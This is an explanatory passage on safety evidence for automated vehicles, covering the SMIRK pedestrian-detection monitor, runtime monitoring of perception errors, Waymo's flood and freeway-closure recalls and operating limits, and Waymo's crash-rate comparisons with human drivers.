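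The researchers kept SMIRK's ODD very small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 kilometers per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They ran each of the eight suitable human figures in the simulator's catalog through 616 scenarios with different walking speeds, directions and distances. They also ran five geometric shapes through 20 scenarios each, as examples of objects for which the car should not brake.

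Three of the figures and the cylinder went into the development data. Internal tests used two more figures, plus the sphere and the cone. Engineers who had not worked on the network then verified it with the remaining figures (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker), the cube and the pyramid.

### How an unfamiliar image becomes an alarm

An out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike the data on which a network was trained. SMIRK looks for such inputs with an autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The check has five steps:

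1. The software cuts out the part of the image inside the detected box and stretches it to the average proportions of a pedestrian.
2. The first half of the autoencoder compresses this picture into 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its original size.
3. The second half rebuilds a picture from those numbers.
4. The software compares the two pictures pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them.
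5. If the average is above 0.004, the monitor raises an alarm and the car does not brake.

With x for the original pixels, x′ for the rebuilt ones and n for their number, the fourth step is

**reconstruction error = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²**

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the threshold corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.06 per pixel.

The 1,024 numbers cannot hold every detail of every possible picture. Training on pedestrians makes the autoencoder keep the details needed to rebuild pedestrians, so it should rebuild a cone badly. But it may rebuild a plain, unfamiliar shape quite well, and a person in unusual clothes badly.

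Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for noticing nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone in the road changed the reconstruction error too little, because most of the image was still ordinary road and sky. When they gave it only the detected box, the monitor could tell cylinders from people at a distance, but not close up. They attribute the close-up failures to a shortage of close-up training images, and they switched the monitor off for objects less than ten meters away.

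The threshold determines which kind of mistake the monitor makes. In an invented example, the detection network reports 100,000 pedestrians, and 100 of these reports are false.

| Threshold | False detections that the monitor accepts (of 100) | Real pedestrians that it rejects (of 99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 0.004 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 0.006 | 40 | 200 |

At 0.004, the monitor catches 90% of the false detections, but 2,000 of its 2,090 alarms are for real pedestrians. This happens with any monitor whose target is rare. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms, and the best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Borg and colleagues set their threshold so that the monitor rejected about as many objects in the validation data as there were non-pedestrians. This rule is convenient but doesn't account for that harm.

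Once SMIRK's monitor has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. A single false alarm on a pedestrian therefore cancels braking for that pedestrian altogether. Without this rule, at ten images per second, one wrongly rejected image would delay braking by only a tenth of a second.

### What happened with new pedestrians

The detection network alone broke the limit on false detections in both rounds of testing. The monitor brought it well below the limit, but the price differed greatly between the rounds. These are the numbers of images within 80 meters:

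| Data | False detections, network alone | False detections, with monitor | Misses, network alone | Misses, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

In the internal test, the monitor added only 20 misses in about 100,000 images of pedestrians. In verification, it added 2,762 in about 150,000, or nine for each false detection it removed. All the added misses in verification involved pedestrians within 50 meters, where braking is most urgent.

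About 92% of the extra misses were of the construction worker. The network alone missed him in less than 0.1% of images, and adding the monitor raised this to 3.8%. The development data had contained only a man and a woman in casual or business-casual clothes and a man in business clothes, so the worker presumably differed too much from the images used to train the autoencoder. The monitor was designed to reject such detections because SMIRK is required to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data, but the detections of the worker were correct.

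SMIRK's miss rate was 3.2%, still within the 7% limit. Another requirement is that in 99% of all sequences of five successive images, the system misses a pedestrian at most once. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences contained two or more misses, compared with 0.13% without it. Borg and colleagues count 2.3% as a pass because their results table allows 3%, but their list of requirements allows only 1%, which the network meets only without the monitor.

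They then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover all pairs of conditions. The car braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 meters away. The car did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. A repetition with random changes of up to 10% also went well. However, only four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker. If the monitor rejects him 3.8% of the time, the chance of seeing this at least once in four scenarios is about one in seven.

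### A complete safety case for a simulated road

The safety case follows the AMLAS process from York and consists of 34 documents and other items of evidence. It starts from the requirement that the whole system brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Two further requirements follow from this one, to recognize pedestrians and to reject false detections that are unlike the training data. Test results, checks of the data and formal inspections by the project partners support the claims. Borg and colleagues conclude that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK within its ODD, and note that the case became large even for such a simple road.

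Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds for a simulated world. The simulator contains only what someone puts there, and apart from the scripted figures and shapes, only the clouds vary. On a real road, the network would also have to ignore mailboxes, statues, dogs and posters of people, so its rate of false detections in the simulator is a poor guide to false braking in traffic. All simulated pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all shapes shared a simpler one. They expect the parts of the safety case about data and deployment to change most for a real car, and they warn against ever using SMIRK in one.

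The verification set is also less varied than its size suggests. Its 202,712 images with a pedestrian show only three different human figures, and replacing the construction worker with another businesswoman would have hidden the monitor's main weakness. SMIRK gives other developers a worked example of a full argument, with enough published data to find the weak points.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

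The construction worker illustrates a general objection to this kind of monitor. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should find inputs on which the network is wrong, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. They call the inputs that a particular network gets right its scope, and everything else "out of model scope". A monitor for unfamiliar inputs raises useless alarms when the network gets such inputs right, and it misses the network's errors on familiar ones.

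It is also unclear where unfamiliarity begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs step by step. At the first step, the network still got 80% of the images right, down from 94%. Someone has to decide whether such images count as unfamiliar, and the choice affects how good a monitor appears. It is much clearer whether the network's answer is right, at least when the images have labels.

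To find out how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which they could do because they knew which dataset each image came from. They combined two networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and counted how many of the networks' errors the detector would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments. It did worse when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. The results of a comparison of six real monitors also depended on whether the researchers scored them on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting errors.

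These were experiments on classifying small images, so the 7% does not carry over to driving. It also depends on the mixture of images in the test, which is probably less favorable on the road. Suppose a network is wrong about 1% of familiar objects and all unfamiliar ones, and one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar. About 1.1% of its outputs are wrong, but only about one in eleven of these errors involves an unfamiliar object, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would miss the other ten.

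A reasonable reply is that developers can measure errors only on labeled data, which come from conditions that somebody thought to record. An alarm for unfamiliar input needs no labels, and it signals that the test results may not apply to the images the car is recording. The network might be right about a new kind of vehicle, but the developer has no evidence that it will be. This justifies treating the alarm as a reason for caution and saving the recording so that someone can label it. A safety case, however, would need the number of failures caught, and this argument does not justify using the number of unfamiliar images caught in its place.

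Guérin and colleagues also want to keep the existing monitors. Most of them can be used to find errors without modification, and only the scoring has to change. Monitors can be improved by setting them up without the training images that the network gets wrong, since these should not define what is normal. For a simple monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with no visible loss of precision.

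Later work has largely adopted their criterion. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the distinction to aircraft that use cameras to land, and describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

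*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses nearly the same term for something else. In that paper, an input is out of scope if the network's internal activity lacks the features on which its output normally relies. A runway image might look ordinary and produce a confident position estimate even though those features are absent. Such a monitor could catch a network that is guessing or right by accident. But a network can have all the usual features and still be wrong, so the developer would again have to test the monitor against actual errors.

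### Comparing sensors and successive images

Other monitors check whether the outputs are consistent with each other, rather than whether the input is familiar. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compare a list of objects from a camera with one from lidar. The software calculates a region around the car from its speed and steering, and drops objects outside it. It then matches objects across the two lists that have similar type, distance, width and height. If an object in either list has no match, the monitor reports an inconsistency.

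This comparison catches a pedestrian whom only one sensor detects, which SMIRK's monitor cannot do. But two empty lists count as consistent, so the comparison raises no alarm if both networks miss her. As with Mobileye's two sensing systems, its value depends on how often both channels fail together. In the experiment, both channels used the same type of detection network and took their distances from the same lidar camera, so they shared two possible causes of error.

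Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes with a wooden dummy or a toy traffic light. Its output was as expected each time. The test shows that the program works as designed, but three scenes are too few to estimate an error rate.

A disagreement between two sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) address this in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* by combining many such comparisons. If the camera disagrees with both lidar and radar, but those two agree, the simplest explanation is a camera fault. One of their methods looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results. If a comparison between two sensors can pass when both are wrong, this method is guaranteed to identify the faults only when fewer than half of the possible faults occur at once. With three sensors, that means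 one fault.

The simplest explanation can be dangerously wrong. If lidar and radar both miss a pedestrian whom the camera detects, this method identifies the camera as faulty. Antonante and colleagues therefore also developed versions that learn from data how likely each fault is and how reliable each comparison is.

Their monitors can also compare successive moments. An obstacle should not vanish unless it leaves the sensor's field of view, and it should not jump several meters in a fraction of a second. This check can reveal that a network has lost a pedestrian it had already detected, but not that it has missed one from the start. In simulated tests with Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, adding comparisons over time helped the monitors identify faults slightly better. The monitors typically took less than five milliseconds to run, and in realistic scenarios they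 gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident.

Antonante and colleagues also derive a limit on how many mistakes a monitor will make on average:

**expected mistakes ≤ average mistakes in the test + F × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))**

F is the number of possible faults, n is the number of independent test samples, and δ is the chance that the limit is wrong. The Apollo setup had 16 possible faults. To estimate the average number of mistakes to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, a developer would need about 47,000 independent samples with the same mixture of faults as in use.

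A monitor's average error rate is a poor measure of safety when faults are rare. If one sample in 10,000 contains a fault, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of only 0.0001, yet it misses every fault. A developer has to measure the share of faults that the monitor catches.

### How many failures it takes to test a monitor

If a monitor misses 10% of perception failures, the rate of unhandled failures is a tenth of what it would be without the monitor, provided the car reacts safely to every alarm:

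unhandled failures per kilometer = failures per kilometer × probability that the monitor misses a failure

To show that the second factor is at most 10%, the developer collects independent failures and checks that the monitor catches all of them. A monitor that misses exactly 10% of failures catches n in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 29, so catching 29 out of 29 is enough for 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one, the developer needs 46 failures in total.

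Collecting 29 failures can take a lot of driving because good perception networks seldom fail. Suppose the car is allowed at most one unhandled failure per million kilometers. Showing this directly takes about 3 million kilometers of driving without an unhandled failure. With a monitor, the network is allowed to fail more often. The table shows how far the car has to drive to collect the 29 failures if the network fails exactly as often as allowed.

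| Monitor may miss at most | Network may fail once per | Failures needed, all caught | Driving needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 km | 29 | 2.9 million km |
| 1% | 10,000 km | 299 | 3.0 million km |
| 0.1% | 1,000 km | 2,995 | 3.0 million km |

The distance stays almost the same, because a network that fails more often produces more failures to test the monitor on, but the monitor also has to be better. So a monitor can make the car much safer without shortening ordinary road testing. As with false collision predictions and redundant sensors, road testing gets shorter only if the failures can be collected more easily elsewhere, such as on a test track, in a simulator or from old recordings.

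Failures staged or simulated to test a monitor have to resemble the ones that occur in traffic. Nearly all the false detections that SMIRK's monitor removed in verification were of one object, the pyramid, which appeared in 20 scenarios. Even if each scenario counted as an independent failure, catching all 20 would show only that the monitor misses at most 14% of false detections of pyramids. If a developer tests a monitor on 29 staged failures in fog, but 30% of the failures in traffic have a different cause that the monitor cannot detect, it will miss at least 30% of the failures in traffic, even if it caught all 29 in the test.

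The monitor may also fail on the same inputs as the detector. A detector that mistakes a statue for a pedestrian is responding to a human shape, and an autoencoder trained on pedestrians may reconstruct that shape well. Testing the monitor on objects that the detector never mistakes for pedestrians therefore makes the monitor look better than it is. Only the detector's failures count towards the 29, and several successive images of one statue count as a single failure.

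Retraining the detector changes which images it fails on. Because a network's scope is specific to that network, the developer has to run the old failures through the new version, discard those it now gets right, and find new ones to replace them.

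## Waymo's flooded-road recall: monitoring the conditions a car drives in

SMIRK's monitor checks whether a detected figure looks familiar. Another kind of run-time monitor checks whether the car is still inside its ODD. Test results from dry and moderately wet roads don't show how a car will behave in a flood, so the car has to recognize a flood and stay out of it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater after detecting it.

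### What the recall notice describes

San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. The car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water washed it into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

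Waymo gives its own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. Waymo reports that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". It describes the defect as software that, on faster roads, may slow down for such water without stopping. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

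Waymo owns all of these cars, and it applied an interim remedy to the whole fleet on the day of the flood. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, while the company was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listed the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended notice.

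### Which step failed

Keeping a car inside its ODD takes four steps. The developer states the permitted conditions, the car or its operator senses the actual conditions, the software decides when those are no longer permitted, and the car reaches a safe state, such as being parked on dry ground.

In San Antonio, the software detected water that might be too deep, so sensing worked at least in part. The notice shows a failure at the third step, since the car never decided to stop. It doesn't explain why, and Waymo left the cause field blank. The software may have estimated that the water was shallow enough to drive through, or rated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous. It may also have detected the water too late, which would make this partly a sensing failure. On a dry road, a car going 40 mph needs about 20 meters to stop under hard braking and over 50 under gentle braking. It needs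 more on a wet road. The notice gives neither the water's depth nor the distance at which the car detected it.

It is also unclear whether the flooded road was outside the conditions permitted at the time. The interim remedy excluded "additional operating conditions", which suggests that Waymo already had some weather limits, but the notice doesn't list them.

The decision is difficult because a needless stop also does harm. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin blocked traffic at a stretch of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Let p be the probability that the water is impassable, H the harm of driving into impassable water, and S the harm of stopping for nothing. Stopping is better if p × H is larger than (1 − p) × S, which gives

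**p > S / (S + H)**

If driving into impassable water is 50 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is impassable is above about 2%. By that rule, it should normally stop for "potentially untraversable" water. But it will then often stop for water it could have crossed, as the car in Austin apparently did.

### Turning a flood into something measurable

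A monitor can only enforce a limit it can check, such as "visibility of at least 150 meters". "No bad weather" is too vague. ISO 34503, the 2023 standard for describing an ODD, divides its attributes into scenery (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). Environmental conditions also include smoke, over which Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox issued a recall in July 2026.

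In California, a manufacturer must identify the ODD when it applies for a permit to deploy driverless cars, and it needs approval before expanding the area where they operate, according to a letter from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026). These rules cover the first step, but the car still has to tell whether it is inside the approved conditions.

The danger of a flooded road depends mainly on how deep the water is and how fast it is flowing, but a camera records only the surface. Water that looks shallow can hide washed-out pavement or a fast current, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Developers therefore also use weather feeds, which show where heavy rain is falling, and maps of roads that are low-lying or have flooded before. Neither is a good guide by itself, because heavy rain leaves most roads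 passable and a low road is usually dry. Together they can identify roads that the cars should avoid for the next few hours, which is roughly how Waymo's interim remedy worked.

### The interim remedy in Atlanta

The remedy had been in place for a month when a storm hit Atlanta on 20 May. One weather station measured 4.27 inches of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). Waymo had to recover one car from the water, and the storm held up "a handful" of others.

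One of the cars was carrying a newspaper videographer, whose account appears in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The car got stuck three times. First, while trying to pull over for safety, it pulled into a flooded church parking lot, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally it stopped in the water under a bridge, where cars in the other lane were getting through more easily.

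The car had trouble at more than one step of the ride. Driving into water at normal speed suggests that it did not detect the water, whereas the car in San Antonio at least slowed down. It also failed to reach a safe state, because the parking lot it chose to stop in had the same hazard it was trying to avoid.

Waymo told the newspaper that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are only one of its inputs. This explains why the weather limits came too late, but even with limits based on weather data, a car still needs to recognize water itself. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather feed would report.

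### The September software and the November storm

Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio on 17 September, according to Karlis's *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (2026), published that day. By then Waymo had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, and had made its alerts respond faster to changing weather, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). In October the company opened the service to all riders in the city. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) mentions the new flood detection but doesn't identify it as the recall's final remedy, and gives no figures on how many floods the updated cars have encountered or avoided.

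On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Several Waymo cars couldn't get through and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). One blocked a flooded intersection and another was out of action elsewhere (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at around 11 a.m., so a missing forecast can't explain why the cars got stuck.

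The episode does not prove that the new software failed, because a car that stops at the edge of deep water, as the recall requires, also blocks the street. The recall also concerns faster roads, and these were city streets. To show that the remedy works, Waymo would have to report how many impassable floods its updated cars encountered on fast roads and how many they stayed out of, since even millions of dry miles would add almost nothing to that count.

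### What a restriction saves

The simplest way to reduce the evidence needed is to exclude a driving condition altogether. A developer who excludes snow doesn't have to show that the car can drive in snow, only that it will not drive in it. The same applies to floods, where a restriction can also split one demanding claim into two easier ones.

Suppose a fleet would meet one impassable flood per million miles, and the developer accepts one entry into such a flood per 100 million miles. The cars may then enter at most 1% of the floods. Showing this directly at 90% confidence takes 230 independent floods without a single entry. (These numbers are invented.)

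Now suppose the weather limits keep the cars away from 90% of floods, and the cars stop in time at 90% of the rest. They then enter 10% × 10% = 1% of the floods, as before. Showing each 90% rate with 95% confidence takes 29 floods without a failure, or 58 in total. The confidence in the 1% figure is then at least 90%, by the rule for combining two estimates in the emergency-brake example.

Engineers can gather half of this evidence without a car. They can take 29 past floods from public records, feed the weather data from those days into their system, and check whether it would have closed the road in time. For the other half, they need sensor data of flooded roads, which they can record on a test track, or generate if the simulated floods are realistic enough. A storm that floods ten streets provides little more evidence than one that floods a single street, because the same forecast covers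 all ten.

The saving depends on testing the car with floods that the weather limits miss, such as the sudden one in Atlanta, because those are the only floods it will encounter. They may be harder to recognize than the average flood. If the car stops at only half of them, the fleet enters 5% of all floods, five times the accepted share.

In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) restrict the ODD in response to faults inside the car. The software stores a description of the ODD and narrows it when a component fails, which works only if the car detects the failure. A car that has lost its long-range sensor, for example, might have to leave the freeway but could continue slowly on city streets. This also limits what the developer has to validate, since the damaged car needs evidence only for the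 conditions in which it may still drive.

### What it costs

Restrictions make the service less available. In May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities because of floods and forecasts of more rain. Service in Atlanta resumed after about a week, according to CBS News' *Waymos back on Atlanta roads after severe weather led to suspended service*. Closing a whole city keeps the cars out of floods much more reliably than closing individual roads, but it also stops many trips that would have been safe. A company with paying riders therefore has a reason to make its limits as narrow as its data allow, although narrow limits are the most likely to miss a flooded road.

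A developer also cannot exclude a condition that nobody has listed. California's new rules partly address this. They let emergency officials send companies a temporary no-entry zone, which cars already inside must leave, Sierra Daily News reports. Such a zone could keep cars away from a burst water main or a gas leak even if they can't recognize the hazard, but only after someone has reported it and an official has drawn the zone.

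When a storm suddenly creates conditions outside the ODD where cars are already driving, they have to stop where they are or drive through some of those conditions to get out. Reducing the fleet before a storm, as Waymo did in San Francisco, lowers the number of cars in this position but doesn't help those still on the road.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks in the same months. Its June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the third from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

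| When and where (2026) | Cars that entered | What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | The cars didn't recognize signs closing the ramps | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | The cars drove between cones into closed lanes | No driverless freeway trips, new software from 16 June, and a gradual return from 25 June |
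| 5 November, near Burlingame, California | 3 | The cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 | A California ban on 11 November, and a halt to driverless freeway trips in all markets |

The Phoenix entries were failures of sensing. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards, but it doesn't say how many cars each cause affected. The second cause is a failure of decision, like the one in San Antonio. The June software addressed both causes and made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Slowing was not enough at the flood, but it is a sensible first response near road workers because the harm from a collision depends heavily on speed.

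The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days. Because the cars shared their software and surroundings, these entries are closer to three independent failures than to 13. A fleet can go for weeks without an entry and then have several in one night, so a period without entries after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

The remedy for this recall was not sufficient. All the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, but the entries near Burlingame came four months later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, but had no final fix ready, according to Hale's (2026) *Waymo Recall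 Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo says that none of these events caused a collision or injury, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The software may still have made entries rarer, but checking this would require knowing how many closures the cars passed before and after the update.

Keeping the cars off freeways altogether is cruder but much easier to enforce. A car can tell from its map whether it is on a freeway, but it has to recognize a construction zone from cones and signs that workers may have put out an hour earlier. A restriction is generally most dependable when the car can easily tell where it applies, even if it also rules out a lot of safe driving.

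The DMV also cited an incident on 6 November in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Such slowdowns may have no cones or signs, so a better detector of construction zones would not necessarily help. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can also deal with emergency vehicles and other road situations.

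### Cameras that can't see

Tesla's driving software relies on cameras and a supervising driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which cars using the software had entered areas where conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The regulator wanted to know whether the software could detect such conditions and respond appropriately.

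In 2026 it upgraded the investigation. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software either had not detected that the cameras were impaired or had not warned the driver until immediately before the crash. A warning that late leaves too little time to reach a safe state, because the car relies on the driver to take over. If the driver needs two seconds to look up and brake, a car at 65 mph travels nearly 60 meters before it begins to slow.

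A camera is poorly placed to judge its own view. An image of a foggy road with a hidden car can look much like an image of a foggy road with no car, so a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images may find nothing wrong. One alternative is to estimate how far the car can see, for example from the most distant lane marking it still detects, and to require that

**visible distance ≥ v × t + v² / (2a)**

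Here v is the speed, t is the time before braking begins, and a is the deceleration. The right-hand side is the car's stopping distance. With 40 meters of visibility, a two-second delay and hard braking on a dry road, the highest safe speed is about 31 mph. A car that could brake by itself after half a second could drive at about 48 mph. The monitor can therefore restrict the speed as the fog thickens instead of waiting until the car has to stop, provided that it still estimates the visible distance correctly when the camera readings are wrong.

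## Waymo's crash record: what millions of driverless miles can show

Once a fleet is in public service, the operator can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo has published such comparisons since 2023. According to Waymo's data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Counting crashes requires no simulator or labeled images, and the count covers the whole car, including its monitors and driving restrictions. The hard part is estimating how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles.

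### From three injury crashes to 183

*Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. The first version of the paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), lists three crashes with a reported injury, all minor, and gives the rate as 0.41 per million miles. The human benchmark was 2.78, or about 20 crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 85% lower. For crashes reported to the police, Waymo's rate was 2.1 and the human benchmark was 4.85, a reduction of 57%. The published version gives reductions of 80% and 55%, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). With so few injury crashes, one more is enough to change the reduction from 85% to 80%.

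Three crashes are too few to give a precise estimate of the crash rate. If the true average for that distance were 8.8 crashes, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer, and if it were 0.6, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which means a reduction of between 56% and 97%.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles, enough to divide the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The overall reductions have hardly changed in Waymo's later releases, except that the reduction in serious injuries has gradually grown.

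| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer with an airbag deployment | Fewer with a serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% | 82% | 95% |

The June 2026 percentages correspond to roughly the following counts. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exactly known.

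| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

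The serious-injury count relies on police reports that Waymo requests from the authorities. If a report doesn't arrive before publication, Waymo marks the case as "unknown". Only three serious-injury crashes are confirmed, so one or two unknown cases would matter.

### The Insurance Institute's 64 crashes

The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had to file with NHTSA on crashes of automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property, incidents involving cars under manual control and events that were not crashes, which left 736 crashes.

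Many of these crashes were trivial. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers report only damage above a threshold, and often fail to report even that. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its sides. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

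Those cars had driven 49.96 million miles, so their rate was 64 / 49.96 = 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The rate ratio is 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32, which means 68% fewer crashes. If a is the number of Waymo crashes and b the number of human ones, the usual approximation for the 95% interval is

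**ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))**

With a = 64, the square root is 0.125, and the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40, as published. Allowing only for chance, the reduction is therefore between 60% and 75%. The human count has practically no effect on the width, because 1/900,509 is tiny. The number of crashes in the smaller group determines the precision, as Waymo points out in reply to critics who think its mileage is too small next to the billions of miles that humans drive.

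The interval doesn't account for errors of judgment in reading the descriptions. Counting only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes with a clear "yes" would raise the reduction to 88%. Counting all 372, including those that hardly anyone would report, would give the cars a crash rate 84% higher than that of human drivers. For Waymo to match the human rate, 203 of its crashes would have to be reportable, which would mean that Teoh and colleagues were wrong about 139 of the 308 they left out. That many errors are hard to believe, even though the descriptions are short, partly redacted and written by the companies.

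They also call their method conservative because many crashes they counted showed no sign of police involvement, but their own percentages don't quite support this. Police appear in the reports for 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". That makes about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. Police may attend a minor crash because a robotaxi is involved, though, and the difference is too small to change the result.

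### Why deaths take longest

The interval narrows as crashes accumulate, and minor crashes accumulate fastest. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about three injury crashes in 0.8 million miles, but it would take them about 14 million miles to have three serious-injury crashes. The RAND calculation gave 275 million miles for deaths.

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 1.85 deaths in 170 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have about a 16% chance (e^(−1.85)) of causing no deaths over that distance. At 271.3 million miles, that chance falls to 5%.

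The national rate is a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads. On surface streets in the regions where Waymo operated, the IIHS data contain 4,895 human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes, or 2.2 vehicles (not deaths) per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be involved in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage still too low for a statistical result, but any fatal crashes would be among its three crashes with a serious injury or worse. Even if all three were fatal, a fleet with the human rate would have a 15% chance of three or fewer. The record on deaths is encouraging but not yet conclusive.

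### Which human drivers, on which streets

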